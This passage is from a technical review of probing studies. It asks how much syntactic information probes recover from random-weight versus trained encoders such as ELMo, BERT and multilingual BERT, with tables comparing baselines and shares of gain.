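Part-of-speech tagging depends mostly on nearby words, and a probe tags more accurately from the first layer of the random LSTM (93.8%) than from the second (90.3%). Researchers had already found the same order in trained translation encoders. Since the architecture can produce this pattern without any training, finding it in a trained encoder does not show that training stores simple grammar in the lower layers.

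*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) later tested for memorisation by comparing a probe's part-of-speech accuracy on words that occur in its training sentences with its accuracy on similar words that don't. The vectors came from a trained Czech–English translation model. With the model's word embeddings, a linear probe was 24.1 points more accurate on the words it had seen after 50 training sentences, and 5.4 points more accurate after 30,000. With the encoder's contextual vectors, the difference shrank from 3.3 points to zero. Probes do memorise words, but they rely on memorisation less when they are given good contextual vectors.

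Ray Choudhury and Kalra applied a similar idea to random encoders, using BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the test items that a probe could answer by repeating a label from its training data, which made up 97% of the items for Penn Treebank tags. Removing them lowered a hidden-layer probe's accuracy from about 83% to 49% with a fully random BERT, and from about 97% to 84% with trained BERT. This is good evidence that probes on random encoders rely more on memorised labels than probes on trained BERT do. It is weaker evidence about whether they memorise configurations of words, because a random embedding gives the probe no help with a word it has never encountered, whatever the context.

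### Do trained encoders work the same way?

Trained encoders also carry much information about neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, repeated the neighbouring-word test on trained BERT and ELMo, with a vocabulary of 8,282 words and about 43,000 training examples. From a single vector in BERT's best layer for each task, a small probe identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three away. ELMo's first layer gave about 44% for either adjacent word. On the same tests, the context-free embeddings gave at most about 12%.

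Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed a "context-only hypothesis", under which a probe solves its task using only the identities of nearby words. They argued that a trained encoder beating a random LSTM does not refute it. Both encoders may supply the neighbouring words, but the trained one may keep a more useful selection of them or compress them into a form the probe can use more easily. Its better score would then reflect better access to the surrounding words, and the encoder would not need to represent parts of speech or parse trees.

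Their results support the memorisation account only indirectly. They show only that a probe could also memorise word configurations from trained vectors, and they include no untrained encoders. The earlier LSTM results rule out the simplest version of the hypothesis, at least for those networks, because the untrained encoders were better at identifying neighbours but worse at tagging than the trained ones.

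The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as syntax. Suppose the vector for "run" reveals that a determiner comes before it but not which one. Zhang and Bowman would treat this as a syntactic feature that goes beyond word identity. Kunz and Kuhlmann could treat it as a compressed record of the context, since they point out that recovering a similar word may be almost as useful as recovering the exact one. Either way, the trained encoder has grouped words in a way that random weights don't, and this grouping lets a probe learn from fewer labeled examples.

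Kunz and Kuhlmann also questioned whether small training sets reliably favour encoders that have learned structure. They trained probes to name the grammatical relation between two words, or to decide whether one depends directly on the other. With up to 1,024 examples on the first task and 512 on the second, BERT's layer 0 beat its sixth layer, the best layer when the probe had more data. They suggested that the probe first learns simple cues, such as "the" attaching to a noun, and that "the" is easier to recognise before the network mixes in context.

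The width of the vectors also affected the results. ELMo's first contextual layer initially beat its embeddings at every training size. Kunz and Kuhlmann then joined each embedding to a copy of itself, to match the contextual layer's 1,024 numbers. The copy added no information, but the embeddings now did better than the contextual layer with up to 2,048 examples. These problems are less serious when comparing random and trained LSTMs, because their contextual vectors have the same width. Even 1% of the treebank also supplies about 9,500 labelled words, several times the number at which the contextual layers of BERT and ELMo overtook their embeddings.

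## How much of ELMo's probe accuracy survives randomised weights?

Zhang and Bowman's random LSTM had both random embeddings and random contextual weights, so either could explain why it fell short of trained encoders. Two 2019 studies separated these factors for ELMo by keeping its trained word vectors and randomising only the layers above. One concluded that learned weights account for over 70% of what those layers add to probe accuracy, but the scores in the other imply that untrained layers reproduce about two thirds of that gain.

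### ELMo's three layers

In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) built ELMo from a forward language model, which predicts the next word, and a backward one, which predicts the previous word. The two models share some weights, and both were trained on about 30 million sentences.

ELMo's layer 0 computes a word's vector from its spelling. It scans the characters with 2,048 filters, then reduces the result to 512 numbers. Even a word missing from the training text gets a useful vector, because endings such as "-ing" and "-ly" are clues to its grammar. This makes layer 0 a strong baseline. The two BiLSTM layers above it each give every word a vector of 1,024 numbers.

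Systems that use ELMo usually combine the three layers into one vector:

v = γ·(s0·h0 + s1·h1 + s2·h2)

Here h0, h1 and h2 are a word's vectors at the three layers. The weights s0, s1 and s2 are positive and sum to 1, and γ scales the result. The system learns all four numbers for each task. Because a probe that receives this mixture can give layer 0 nearly all the weight, even a useless random layer would reduce its accuracy very little.

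### Edge probing

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, a suite of tasks in which a probe labels one or two marked spans of a sentence. For example, given the spans "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun", the probe should label the first as the subject of the second.

The probe first reduces each word's vector to 256 numbers. It then takes a learned weighted average of the vectors within each span and passes the result to a small network with two hidden layers, which gives a probability for each label. Because the average includes only words inside the span, the probe never receives the vectors for "is" and "always". Those words can influence its answer only if the encoder has carried information about them into the vectors for "Atmosphere" and "fun", which layer 0 can't do.

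The suite covers eight kinds of label:

- the part of speech of a word
- the type of a phrase, such as noun phrase (constituents)
- the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on (dependencies)
- the type of a named entity, such as person or organisation
- the role that a phrase plays for a verb, such as who did something and to whom (semantic roles)
- whether two phrases refer to the same thing (coreference)
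- finer properties of a participant, such as whether it is aware of what is happening (proto-roles)
- the relation between two nouns, such as cause and effect

Coreference and proto-roles have two datasets each, so there are ten datasets in all. The training sets range from about 1,800 labelled pairs for the harder coreference test to 2.1 million labelled words for parts of speech. The probe is given the spans to label, so a high score on dependencies does not mean it could find the dependencies itself.

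Tenney and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds. Averaged over the ten datasets, the probe scores 75.4 on ELMo's layer 0 and 84.4 on trained ELMo. The gain is 22.1 points for relations between nouns, 16.0 for semantic roles, 15.4 for constituents and 13.6 for dependencies, but only 6.3 for parts of speech. Trained ELMo shows no gain on the harder coreference test, where both versions do little better than chance.

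### Random orthonormal weights

Tenney and colleagues tested how much of this gain requires training by keeping layer 0 and replacing every weight matrix above it with a random orthonormal one. A square orthonormal matrix only rotates or reflects vectors, so multiplying by it loses no information, but the LSTM's gates and non-linear functions still distort the result.

The random network clearly beat layer 0, but by less than 3 points, compared with 9 for trained ELMo. The learned weights therefore accounted for over 70% of trained ELMo's improvement.

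Tenney and colleagues show the random network's scores on individual tasks only in a chart. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov repeated the experiment on seven of the datasets, mainly to compare codelengths, but they also reported the accuracies. The table lists those accuracies, in per cent, for ELMo's first contextual layer, and the share of gain calculated from them.

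| Task | Layer 0 | Random ELMo | Trained ELMo | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 0.68 |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 0.16 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 0.72 |
| Entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 0.44 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 0.31 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 0.27 |
| Relations between nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 0.69 |

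The random network reproduces most of trained ELMo's gain on dependencies but very little on constituents. Both tasks are syntactic, so the results don't divide neatly into syntax and meaning. The network also reproduces a large share of the gain on relations between nouns, which may come from single words. Tenney and colleagues point out that "caused" anywhere in a sentence suggests a cause-and-effect relation, and they found that adding an unordered list of the sentence's words to layer 0 captured more than 70% of trained ELMo's gain on this task. A random network could give the probe the same clue by passing on a trace of "caused".

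The random network also does better in these figures than in the original result. Summed over the seven tasks, it gains 34.1 points over layer 0, which is 52% of trained ELMo's gain of 66.0. The three missing datasets can't explain the difference. In the original experiment, trained ELMo gained about 90 points over all ten datasets, and the random network's 30% share of that is 27 points, less than it gains here on seven. Voita and Titov probed single layers instead of the mixture, measured accuracy instead of F1, and changed both the probe's loss function and the rule for stopping training. It is unclear which of these differences matters. The 70% figure should probably be read as the result of one set-up, with a plausible range that extends down to about half.

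Overlap between training and test data inflates all of these scores. Ray Choudhury and Kalra count how many test items a probe could answer by repeating a training label: 98% for parts of speech, 71% for entities, 45% for constituents, 38% for dependencies and 3% for relations between nouns. But a probe on layer 0 can repeat labels too, so the overlap raises all three columns of the table and should distort the shares less than the scores. The shares also don't follow the amount of overlap, since the random network's share is about the same for parts of speech and relations between nouns, the tasks with the most and least overlap.

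### Nearby and distant words

Tenney and colleagues also tested how much of trained ELMo's advantage depends only on nearby words. They replaced the first step of the probe with a convolution, which combines each word's layer-0 vector with those of its neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, this closed 72% of the gap between layer 0 and trained ELMo, and with two on each side, it closed 79%.

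The convolution learns from the probe's labelled examples, so it is a more powerful probe on layer 0, not another untrained encoder. Its 72% is therefore consistent with the finding that learned weights account for over 70% of the improvement, because the same improvement can require training and still depend only on adjacent words.

On constituents, the clearest case, a convolution over two neighbours on each side matches trained ELMo, so nearby words are enough for this task. The random network's vectors also contain some information about nearby words, yet the network gains only 1.7 of the 10.5 points in the table. The rest of the information is probably in its vectors in some form, but mixed in a way that the probe can't easily use. Much of what ELMo learned in pretraining may therefore be a good way of combining a word with its immediate neighbours.

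Trained ELMo handles dependencies between distant words better than the convolution or the random network. Tenney and colleagues sorted the dependency examples by the number of words between a word and the one it depends on. The convolution and the random network did best when the two were adjacent and got worse quickly as the distance grew. Trained ELMo lost only 7 points of F1 between adjacent words and words separated by eight others. Long dependencies tend to have different labels from short ones, and those labels may be harder, but all the probes were tested on the same labels.

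The convolution also left a larger gap on coreference, proto-roles, and semantic roles such as purpose or cause. Trained ELMo improves less on most of these tasks, but a larger share of that improvement seems to come from distant words.

### Measuring the distance between words in a tree

In edge probing, the researcher tells the probe which words are related. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether a probe could recover this information from the vectors themselves. They used dependency trees, in which every word except one, the root, attaches to the word it depends on.

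In "Janet will back the bill", the root is "back". "Janet", "will" and "bill" attach to it, and "the" attaches to "bill". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. It is 1 for "Janet" and "back", 2 for "Janet" and "will", and 3 for "Janet" and "the".

The structural probe is a single matrix B that transforms the word vectors so that the squared distance between any two of them approximates their distance in the tree. For words i and j with vectors h(i) and h(j), the squared distance is

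d_B(i, j)² = (B(h(i) − h(j)))ᵀ (B(h(i) − h(j)))

This subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training looks for the B that minimises

Σ over sentences s of (1/|s|²) · Σ over i, j of | d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)² |

where d_T(i, j) is the true distance in the tree and |s| is the number of words in the sentence. A sentence has |s|² pairs of words, so dividing by this number stops long sentences from dominating.

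Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Their main score is UUAS (undirected unlabeled attachment score), the percentage of true links that this tree contains, ignoring direction, label and punctuation. They also report the rank correlation between true and predicted distances.

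A second probe of the same kind uses the squared length of B·h(i) to predict a word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root. Its scores are the percentage of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root and the rank correlation between true and predicted depths.

### Four baselines for tree recovery

Hewitt and Manning compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines that should help a parser but can't parse on their own:

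- **Chain** links each word to the next one, without looking at any vectors.
- **ELMo0** is ELMo's trained layer 0.
- **Decay0** replaces each word's layer-0 vector with a weighted average of all the layer-0 vectors in the sentence. The weight is 1/2^d for a word d places away, so it halves with each step.
- **Proj0** runs one randomly initialised BiLSTM layer over layer 0, with the same 1,024 numbers per word as ELMo.

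All were tested on the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank.

| | UUAS (%) | Root found (%) | Distance correlation | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 | 26.8 | 54.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Chain | 48.9 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Decay0 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Proj0 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 86.5 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

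The chain does well because about half of all links in English join adjacent words. In "Janet will back the bill", it gets two of the four links right, "will" to "back" and "the" to "bill".

Trained embeddings do much worse than the chain because they contain no information about position. If a sentence contains "the" twice, both occurrences have the same vector, so their distance is zero under every B and the spanning tree links them to each other. Embeddings are far better than the chain at finding the root, though, because the root is usually a verb and a word's identity often shows whether it is a verb.

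Decay0 encodes position without a network, by averaging word vectors so that nearby words have similar ones. This alone raises UUAS by 24.9 points over ELMo0, about three quarters of the 33.0-point gain from the random BiLSTM. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from Proj0 made "mostly simple deviations from linearity".

### The share of gain depends on the reference point

With layer 0 as the starting point, the random BiLSTM's share of gain on UUAS is

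(59.8 − 26.8) / (77.0 − 26.8) = 33.0 / 50.2 ≈ 0.66

An untrained layer reproduces about 66% of the improvement that ELMo's first contextual layer makes over its embeddings. But most of the random network's 33-point gain only brings it up to the level of the chain, which contains no information about the sentence except its word order. The random network scores 10.9 points above the chain and trained ELMo scores 28.1 points above it, so the random network reproduces about 39% of ELMo's improvement over the chain.

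The next table repeats the calculation for all four scores, with three reference points in place of the layer-0 score.

| | From ELMo0 | From the chain | From Decay0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUAS | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Distance correlation | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Root found | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Depth correlation | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The share of ELMo's gain over a baseline that survives randomised weights falls as the baseline gets stronger. For links and distances, the chain is a stronger baseline than the embeddings, so the surviving share is smaller when measured against the chain. The share is larger against the chain for roots and depths, where the chain is the weaker baseline. On roots, the random network's 64.4% is far above the chain's 2.9% but only 10.1 points above the embeddings' 54.3%.

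ELMo0 is the right reference point for measuring what an untrained BiLSTM adds to ELMo's embeddings, which is mostly information about which words are close together. For measuring how much of the tree a probe can recover from a network beyond what word proximity provides, the chain is a better reference point for links, and the embeddings are better for the root.

The chain also gives a lower limit on how many links each network recovers between words that aren't adjacent. It finds every link between adjacent words and no others, so the roughly 51% of links it misses all join words further apart. The random network scores 10.9 points higher than the chain, so it must have found at least about 21% of these longer links, even if it found every adjacent one. By the same reasoning, trained ELMo found at least 55% and BERT-large at least 66%.

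Later studies confirm that distance in the sentence also matters a great deal in trained networks. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and found that the probes were more likely to link words that were closer together. In constructed sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separating the subject and verb by three words cut accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. The probes still recovered links far more accurately than a linear baseline.

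Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, found the same decline in five other transformers, including GPT-J with 6 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. It also varied between grammatical relations in ways their frequency did not explain. Links between a verb and an adverbial clause ("the cookies burned because I forgot them") were among the hardest to recover. A single UUAS score therefore combines easy short links, which can also be recovered from a random network, with harder ones that better distinguish trained networks from random ones.

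Layer 0 is also a different reference point in different models. ELMo's layer 0 has no information about position, but BERT adds a position vector to each word before its first layer. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), which tested probes on sentences with invented words, used BERT's layer 0 as one of its baselines and noted that it includes each word's position. When gain is measured from layer 0, the random network's share in ELMo therefore includes some positional information that BERT's baseline already contains.

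### Why the two studies give different shares

The share is below 0.3 in Tenney and colleagues' experiment and 0.66 in Hewitt and Manning's, probably mainly because layer 0 scores so differently in the two. In Tenney and colleagues' edge probing, the probe is given two linked words, such as "Atmosphere" and "fun". The words themselves provide much of the information needed to label the link, and layer 0 scores 80.4 on dependencies. Hewitt and Manning's probe has to find the link, and layer 0 scores 26.8 because it has no information about which words are close together. Almost any mixing of neighbouring vectors, trained or not, adds that information, so the random network gets a large gain that isn't available in edge probing.

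The figure of over 70% is an average over tasks such as parts of speech, entities and coreference, while UUAS measures only dependency trees. On dependency labels, Voita and Titov's accuracies give the random network a share of 0.72, slightly higher than its share on UUAS. The two studies' results on dependencies may therefore differ less than their overall figures suggest, although labelling a known link and finding an unknown one are different tests.

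The networks and probes differ too. Tenney and colleagues gave two layers random orthonormal weight matrices, compared them with trained ELMo's mixture of layers, and used a probe with hidden layers. Hewitt and Manning used one ordinary random BiLSTM layer, compared it with ELMo's first contextual layer, and used a probe that learned only a linear map. No study seems to have changed these choices one at a time.

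Hewitt and Liang varied the probe, using the same Proj0 design. In finding the word that each word depends on, a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, got 79.9% right on Proj0 and 89.7% on ELMo's first contextual layer. A probe with one hidden layer got 86.5% and 92.5%, so the gap shrank from 9.8 points to 6.0. On part-of-speech tagging, the gap shrank from 0.9 points with a linear probe to 0.2 with a hidden layer, although ELMo kept a larger lead in selectivity than in accuracy.

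## How well does a random BERT do?

The ELMo experiments randomised recurrent layers, whereas BERT is a transformer, which Google trained mainly to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. BERT's layer 0 includes each word's position, so a random BERT that keeps its trained embeddings gives a probe the words and their order before any later layer mixes information between words. Probes recover English parse trees about as well from this network as from a random BiLSTM, but in some other languages they do worse than a baseline that links each word to the next. When researchers extract trees without training a probe, a random BERT does worse than this baseline in English too.

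### Parse trees in eleven languages

Multilingual BERT has 12 layers and 110 million weights, and Google trained it on text in 104 languages. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) applied the structural probe to it in eleven of these languages, training a separate probe for each. For the random version, they kept the subword and position embeddings and redrew the contextual weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The redrawn weights are similar in size to the trained ones but have none of the structure that training produced.

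The table compares both networks with the chain baseline, by UUAS in per cent and by distance correlation.

| | UUAS, chain | UUAS, random | UUAS, trained | Correlation, chain | Correlation, random | Correlation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Czech | 45.4 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
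| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 43.2 | 70.7 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Finnish | 50.1 | 54.9 | 76.3 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| German | 42.8 | 55.2 | 83.4 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 53.2 | 74.4 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Latvian | 47.0 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Spanish | 44.6 | 55.3 | 79.4 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
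| Average | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

On average, the random network beats the chain by 5.0 points of UUAS and the trained one beats it by 28.9, so random weights reproduce about 17% of the trained network's improvement. In English the figure is 41%, close to the 39% for the random BiLSTM on ELMo's embeddings. An experiment on English alone would have made the random network look much stronger than it is across languages.

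The random network scores lower than the chain in Arabic, Farsi, Indonesian and Chinese. The first three have the highest chain scores of the eleven languages, which means more of their links join adjacent words and the chain is harder to beat. Chinese doesn't fit this explanation, because its chain score is below average.

However, the random network beats the chain on distance correlation in every language. The contrast is clearest in Farsi, where the random network is 9.4 points worse than the chain on links, but its correlation is 0.12 higher, the second-largest gain in the table.

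The two scores depend on different pairs of words. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs but only 19 links, so the correlation mostly reflects words that aren't linked. A probe can rank these pairs fairly well using only the words' identities and their rough positions in the sentence. A main verb, for example, is close to most other words in the tree, while a determiner sits at the end of a branch and is further from nearly all of them. Links depend on finer comparisons, such as which of two nearby words is closer to a third, and a small error there can replace a correct link with a wrong one. The probe is also trained to fit distances, so it may get some links wrong if that improves the overall fit. The random network therefore probably gives the probe enough information to recover the rough shape of the tree, but not to identify links reliably.

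Chi and colleagues also trained probes on ten languages and tested them on the eleventh. With the trained network, these probes averaged 70.4%, and in every language they beat a probe trained on the random network with that language's own parse trees. Memorised combinations of words should help little in a language with mostly different words, so this is better evidence of learned syntax than the scores within one language. The matching control would transfer a probe between languages on the random network, which would show how much of the 70.4% comes from word order patterns that the languages share.

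### Labelling phrases

Another kind of parse tree groups words into nested phrases. In "Janet will back the bill", the noun phrase "the bill" is inside the verb phrase "back the bill". *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a linear probe could recover such phrases from BERT and related models.

In the first task, the probe gets the vectors of two words and predicts the smallest phrase that contains both, choosing from 28 labels. For "back" and "bill", the answer is a verb phrase. In the second, it gets one word and predicts whether the word begins, ends or falls inside the smallest phrase around it, or forms a phrase alone. In a harder version, it also predicts the type of phrase. Finally, Arps and colleagues combined three linear probes to rebuild whole trees.

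The random BERT that Arps and colleagues tested kept its trained input embeddings, but all its other weights were random. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first three tasks and F1 for whole trees, where a phrase counts only if its label is also correct. The random scores for the first three tasks are calculated from the reported gaps between random BERT and RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained differently.

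| Task | Random BERT | Trained BERT | Trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest shared phrase | 57.9 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Place in phrase | 68.6 | 94.0 | 95.9 |
| Place in phrase and phrase type | 52.0 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| Whole trees (F1) | 51.4 | 80.4 | 82.6 |

These gaps of 25 to 37 points between random and trained BERT are far larger than those for part-of-speech tagging. Label frequencies account for much of the accuracy that random BERT still achieves. About half of all words begin the smallest phrase that contains them, so a probe that always gave this answer would score about 50% on the second task. Random BERT scores about 18 points above that, and trained BERT about 44.

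On the first task, a probe given only the left-hand word's vector from trained RoBERTa scored 66.5%. A probe given both words' vectors from random BERT scored lower.

Arps and colleagues tested whether the trained models did well because they recognised familiar combinations of words, which would be knowledge of meaning more than of grammar. They replaced two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical context, producing sentences such as "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls". After they retrained the probes on this text, RoBERTa's accuracy on the smallest shared phrase fell from 84.4% to 73.7%, and random BERT's fell nearly as much, from 57.9% to 48.5%, so the gap shrank only from 26.5 to 25.2 points. For place and phrase type together, the gap shrank from 38.7 to 31.3 points. Most of the trained model's advantage on these tasks therefore doesn't depend on the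 sentence making sense.

### Reading the attention maps

The probes above use a network's vectors. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) uses attention weights instead, which set how much each word contributes to every other word's next vector. BERT's smaller English version has 144 attention heads, each of which produces a full table of these weights for a sentence.

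Their probe works like a parser. For each word j, it gives every other word i a probability of being the word that j depends on:

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σ over heads k of [ W(k)·(v(i) ⊕ v(j))·α(k, i, j) + U(k)·(v(i) ⊕ v(j))·α(k, j, i) ] )

Here α(k, i, j) is the attention from word i to word j in head k, v(i) is a pretrained GloVe embedding, and ⊕ joins two vectors end to end. The probe learns the weight vectors W(k) and U(k), which let it rely on different heads for different words, for instance on a head that connects determiners to nouns when j is "the".

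The random control kept BERT's trained word and position embeddings and randomised the rest. The scores are percentages of words for which the probe found the correct word, with direction counted:

| | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Always choose the word to the right | 26 |
| Random attention and GloVe | 30 |
| Word distances and GloVe, no attention | 58 |
| Trained attention alone | 61 |
| Trained attention and GloVe | 77 |

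Clark and colleagues included the random control because random encoders had done surprisingly well elsewhere. Here it does only a little over half as well as their other control that uses word embeddings, a small network given GloVe embeddings and the distance between words.

This is probably because random heads spread their attention fairly evenly, which makes α in the formula nearly the same for every pair of words. The terms that involve v(j) are then the same for every candidate i, so they don't affect the choice. The probe can only pick the word that looks most like one that other words depend on. In "Janet will back the bill", it might pick "back" for every other word and get three of the four right, but in a long sentence most words depend on a word other than the one it picks.

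Random BERT can be a strong or very weak baseline depending on which part of the network the probe reads, because its vectors still contain the words and their positions, while its attention weights contain little information about either.

### Taking away the trained probe

All the scores so far come from probes trained on thousands of parsed sentences. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) removes this training step. Its method has no adjustable weights and uses only how BERT's output changes when words are hidden.

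To measure how much "back" matters to "bill", for example, they first hide "bill" and record BERT's vector at that position. They then hide "back" as well and record the vector again. The distance between the two vectors is the influence of "back" on "bill":

f(i, j) = distance( H(sentence without i) at i, H(sentence without i and j) at i )

H stands for BERT's output. Computing the influence for every pair of words gives a table, and a standard parsing algorithm then finds the tree whose links have the largest total influence. Wu and colleagues gave the algorithm the root word for both BERT and the baselines.

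They tested the method on *Wall Street Journal* sentences of up to ten words and on 1,000 English sentences of ordinary length. They also applied it to scientific abstracts, hiding whole clauses to recover how clauses relate to one another, this time without supplying the root. The table gives the percentage of correct links, where a link is correct only if its direction is also right.

| | Short sentences | Ordinary sentences | Clauses in abstracts |
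|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit depends on the next | 49.5 | 35.0 | 10.7 |
| Each unit depends on the previous | 20.6 | 10.7 | 41.5 |
| Random BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Trained BERT | 58.6 | 41.7 | 34.2 |

Random BERT scores below both chains in every column. In a ten-word sentence, a guess among the other nine words is right 11% of the time, and guesses are right more often in shorter sentences. Random BERT's 16.9% is therefore not much better than guessing.

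Most of a random encoder's apparent skill at syntax seems to come from the trained probe. Random multilingual BERT with a trained probe recovers 57.4% of English links when direction is ignored, while trained BERT without one recovers 52.1% on the ordinary sentences. The same is true of phrases. Wu and colleagues obtained an F1 of 42.1 from trained BERT without a probe, ignoring phrase labels, whereas Arps and colleagues obtained 51.4 from random BERT with one, even though they required correct labels. The test sets differ, so the exact margins mean little, but a probe trained on enough parsed sentences can clearly outweigh the benefit of pretraining.

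This doesn't mean that trained BERT contains almost no syntax either. Wu and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, since nothing makes BERT's influences follow the conventions linguists use. In "on Sunday", for example, their method treats "on" as the main word, while the main word in the reference trees is "Sunday". Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that distances between a trained model's vectors match parse trees far less well before a probe transforms the vectors than after. Both kinds of network need a probe to reveal most of what their vectors contain, but only the trained kind beats the chain without one.

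Perturbed masking also measures how much hiding one word changes another word's vector, and a random network can preserve information without showing useful patterns of influence. If its heads spread attention evenly, hiding "back" or "the" changes the vector for "bill" by a similar amount, even if a probe could recover both words from that vector. Wu and colleagues also describe randomising BERT's weights without exempting the embeddings, whereas Chi and colleagues kept the trained embeddings. The drop from 57.4% to near chance therefore reflects the lack of a probe, the different kind of measurement and probably the loss of trained embeddings. Running perturbed masking on random contextual weights with trained embeddings would remove the difference in embeddings.

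### Does a random transformer layer add context?

Adding one random BiLSTM layer to ELMo's embeddings, which lack word positions, more than doubled the percentage of links recovered, to 59.8%. The figure for random multilingual BERT was similar, at 57.4%, but BERT's layer 0 already contains word positions, so the random layers may have added nothing.

The experiment with multilingual BERT has no layer-0 baseline, so it can't settle this. Chi and colleagues left the baseline out because Hewitt and Manning had found uncontextualised embeddings to be a weak one. But that finding came from ELMo, and embeddings that include position could do much better.

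Other evidence suggests that random transformer layers mainly pass on their input. Chi and colleagues found that the random network scored about the same at every layer. If each layer mixed in useful context, or made the words much harder to tell apart, the scores should change with depth. They do in a random LSTM, where part-of-speech accuracy falls from the first layer to the second. Trained multilingual BERT's scores also vary with depth and are highest at layers 7 and 8.

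Uniform attention would explain the flat scores. A head that attends equally to all words adds the same average to each word's vector. The structural probe uses only differences between vectors, so this average mostly cancels out, leaving information about the original words and their positions.

On part-of-speech tagging, Ray Choudhury and Kalra's fully random BERT scored about 83%, less than a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman's fully random LSTM beat this kind of baseline, so it must have given the probe usable context. The studies used different probes, and BERT splits rare words into pieces, so this is not a clean comparison of architectures. But together with the flat scores and the weak attention maps, it suggests that a random transformer layer provides less usable context than a random LSTM layer. A simple, direct test would be to train the same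 probe on BERT's layer 0 and on each random layer above it, then subtract the layer 0 score from each of the others.

### Few random controls for decoder models

The results for BERT may not carry over to most current language models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. These are decoders, which predict the next word and attend only to earlier ones. A random decoder can't mix the noun in "the bill" into the vector for "the", because the noun comes later. Pythia and Llama also have no position vectors at layer 0, since they represent position inside the attention heads. In these models, a probe can get information about word order only from the outputs of the random layers.

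Random-weight controls seem to be rare in recent syntactic and semantic probing of decoders. Researchers more often use random labels, simple word-order baselines, or comparisons between trained models, which are useful but test other things. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, for example, GPT-2's distance correlation on sentences with invented words was 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a chain baseline. This shows that the probe's success on GPT-2 depended heavily on familiar words, but it doesn't separate what GPT-2 learned about those words from what an untrained GPT-2 would preserve.

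Diego-Simón and colleagues compared structural probes on Llama-2 and Mistral with raw vector distances, noisy word-order distances and random distances. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained linear probes on Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights. The probes covered parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and broad word meanings, with random labels as a control.

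*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tested 13 pretrained decoders from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It looked for signs of phases, the units in which sentences are built, according to one theory of grammar, and found the predicted pattern across clauses in all 13. The result is unlikely to be chance with so many models in agreement, but all of them are transformers, so the design they share could still contribute to it. Checking this with a random control would have taken little compute, since training and testing all the probes took less than two hours on one graphics card.

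*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.1. Linear probes could identify inflections such as past tense or plural about equally well at every layer, but dictionary forms became harder to identify in deeper layers. Because models with different training showed the same pattern, Li and Subramani suggested that it comes from the transformer architecture. They tested this by probing models partway through training and found that the pattern appears early.

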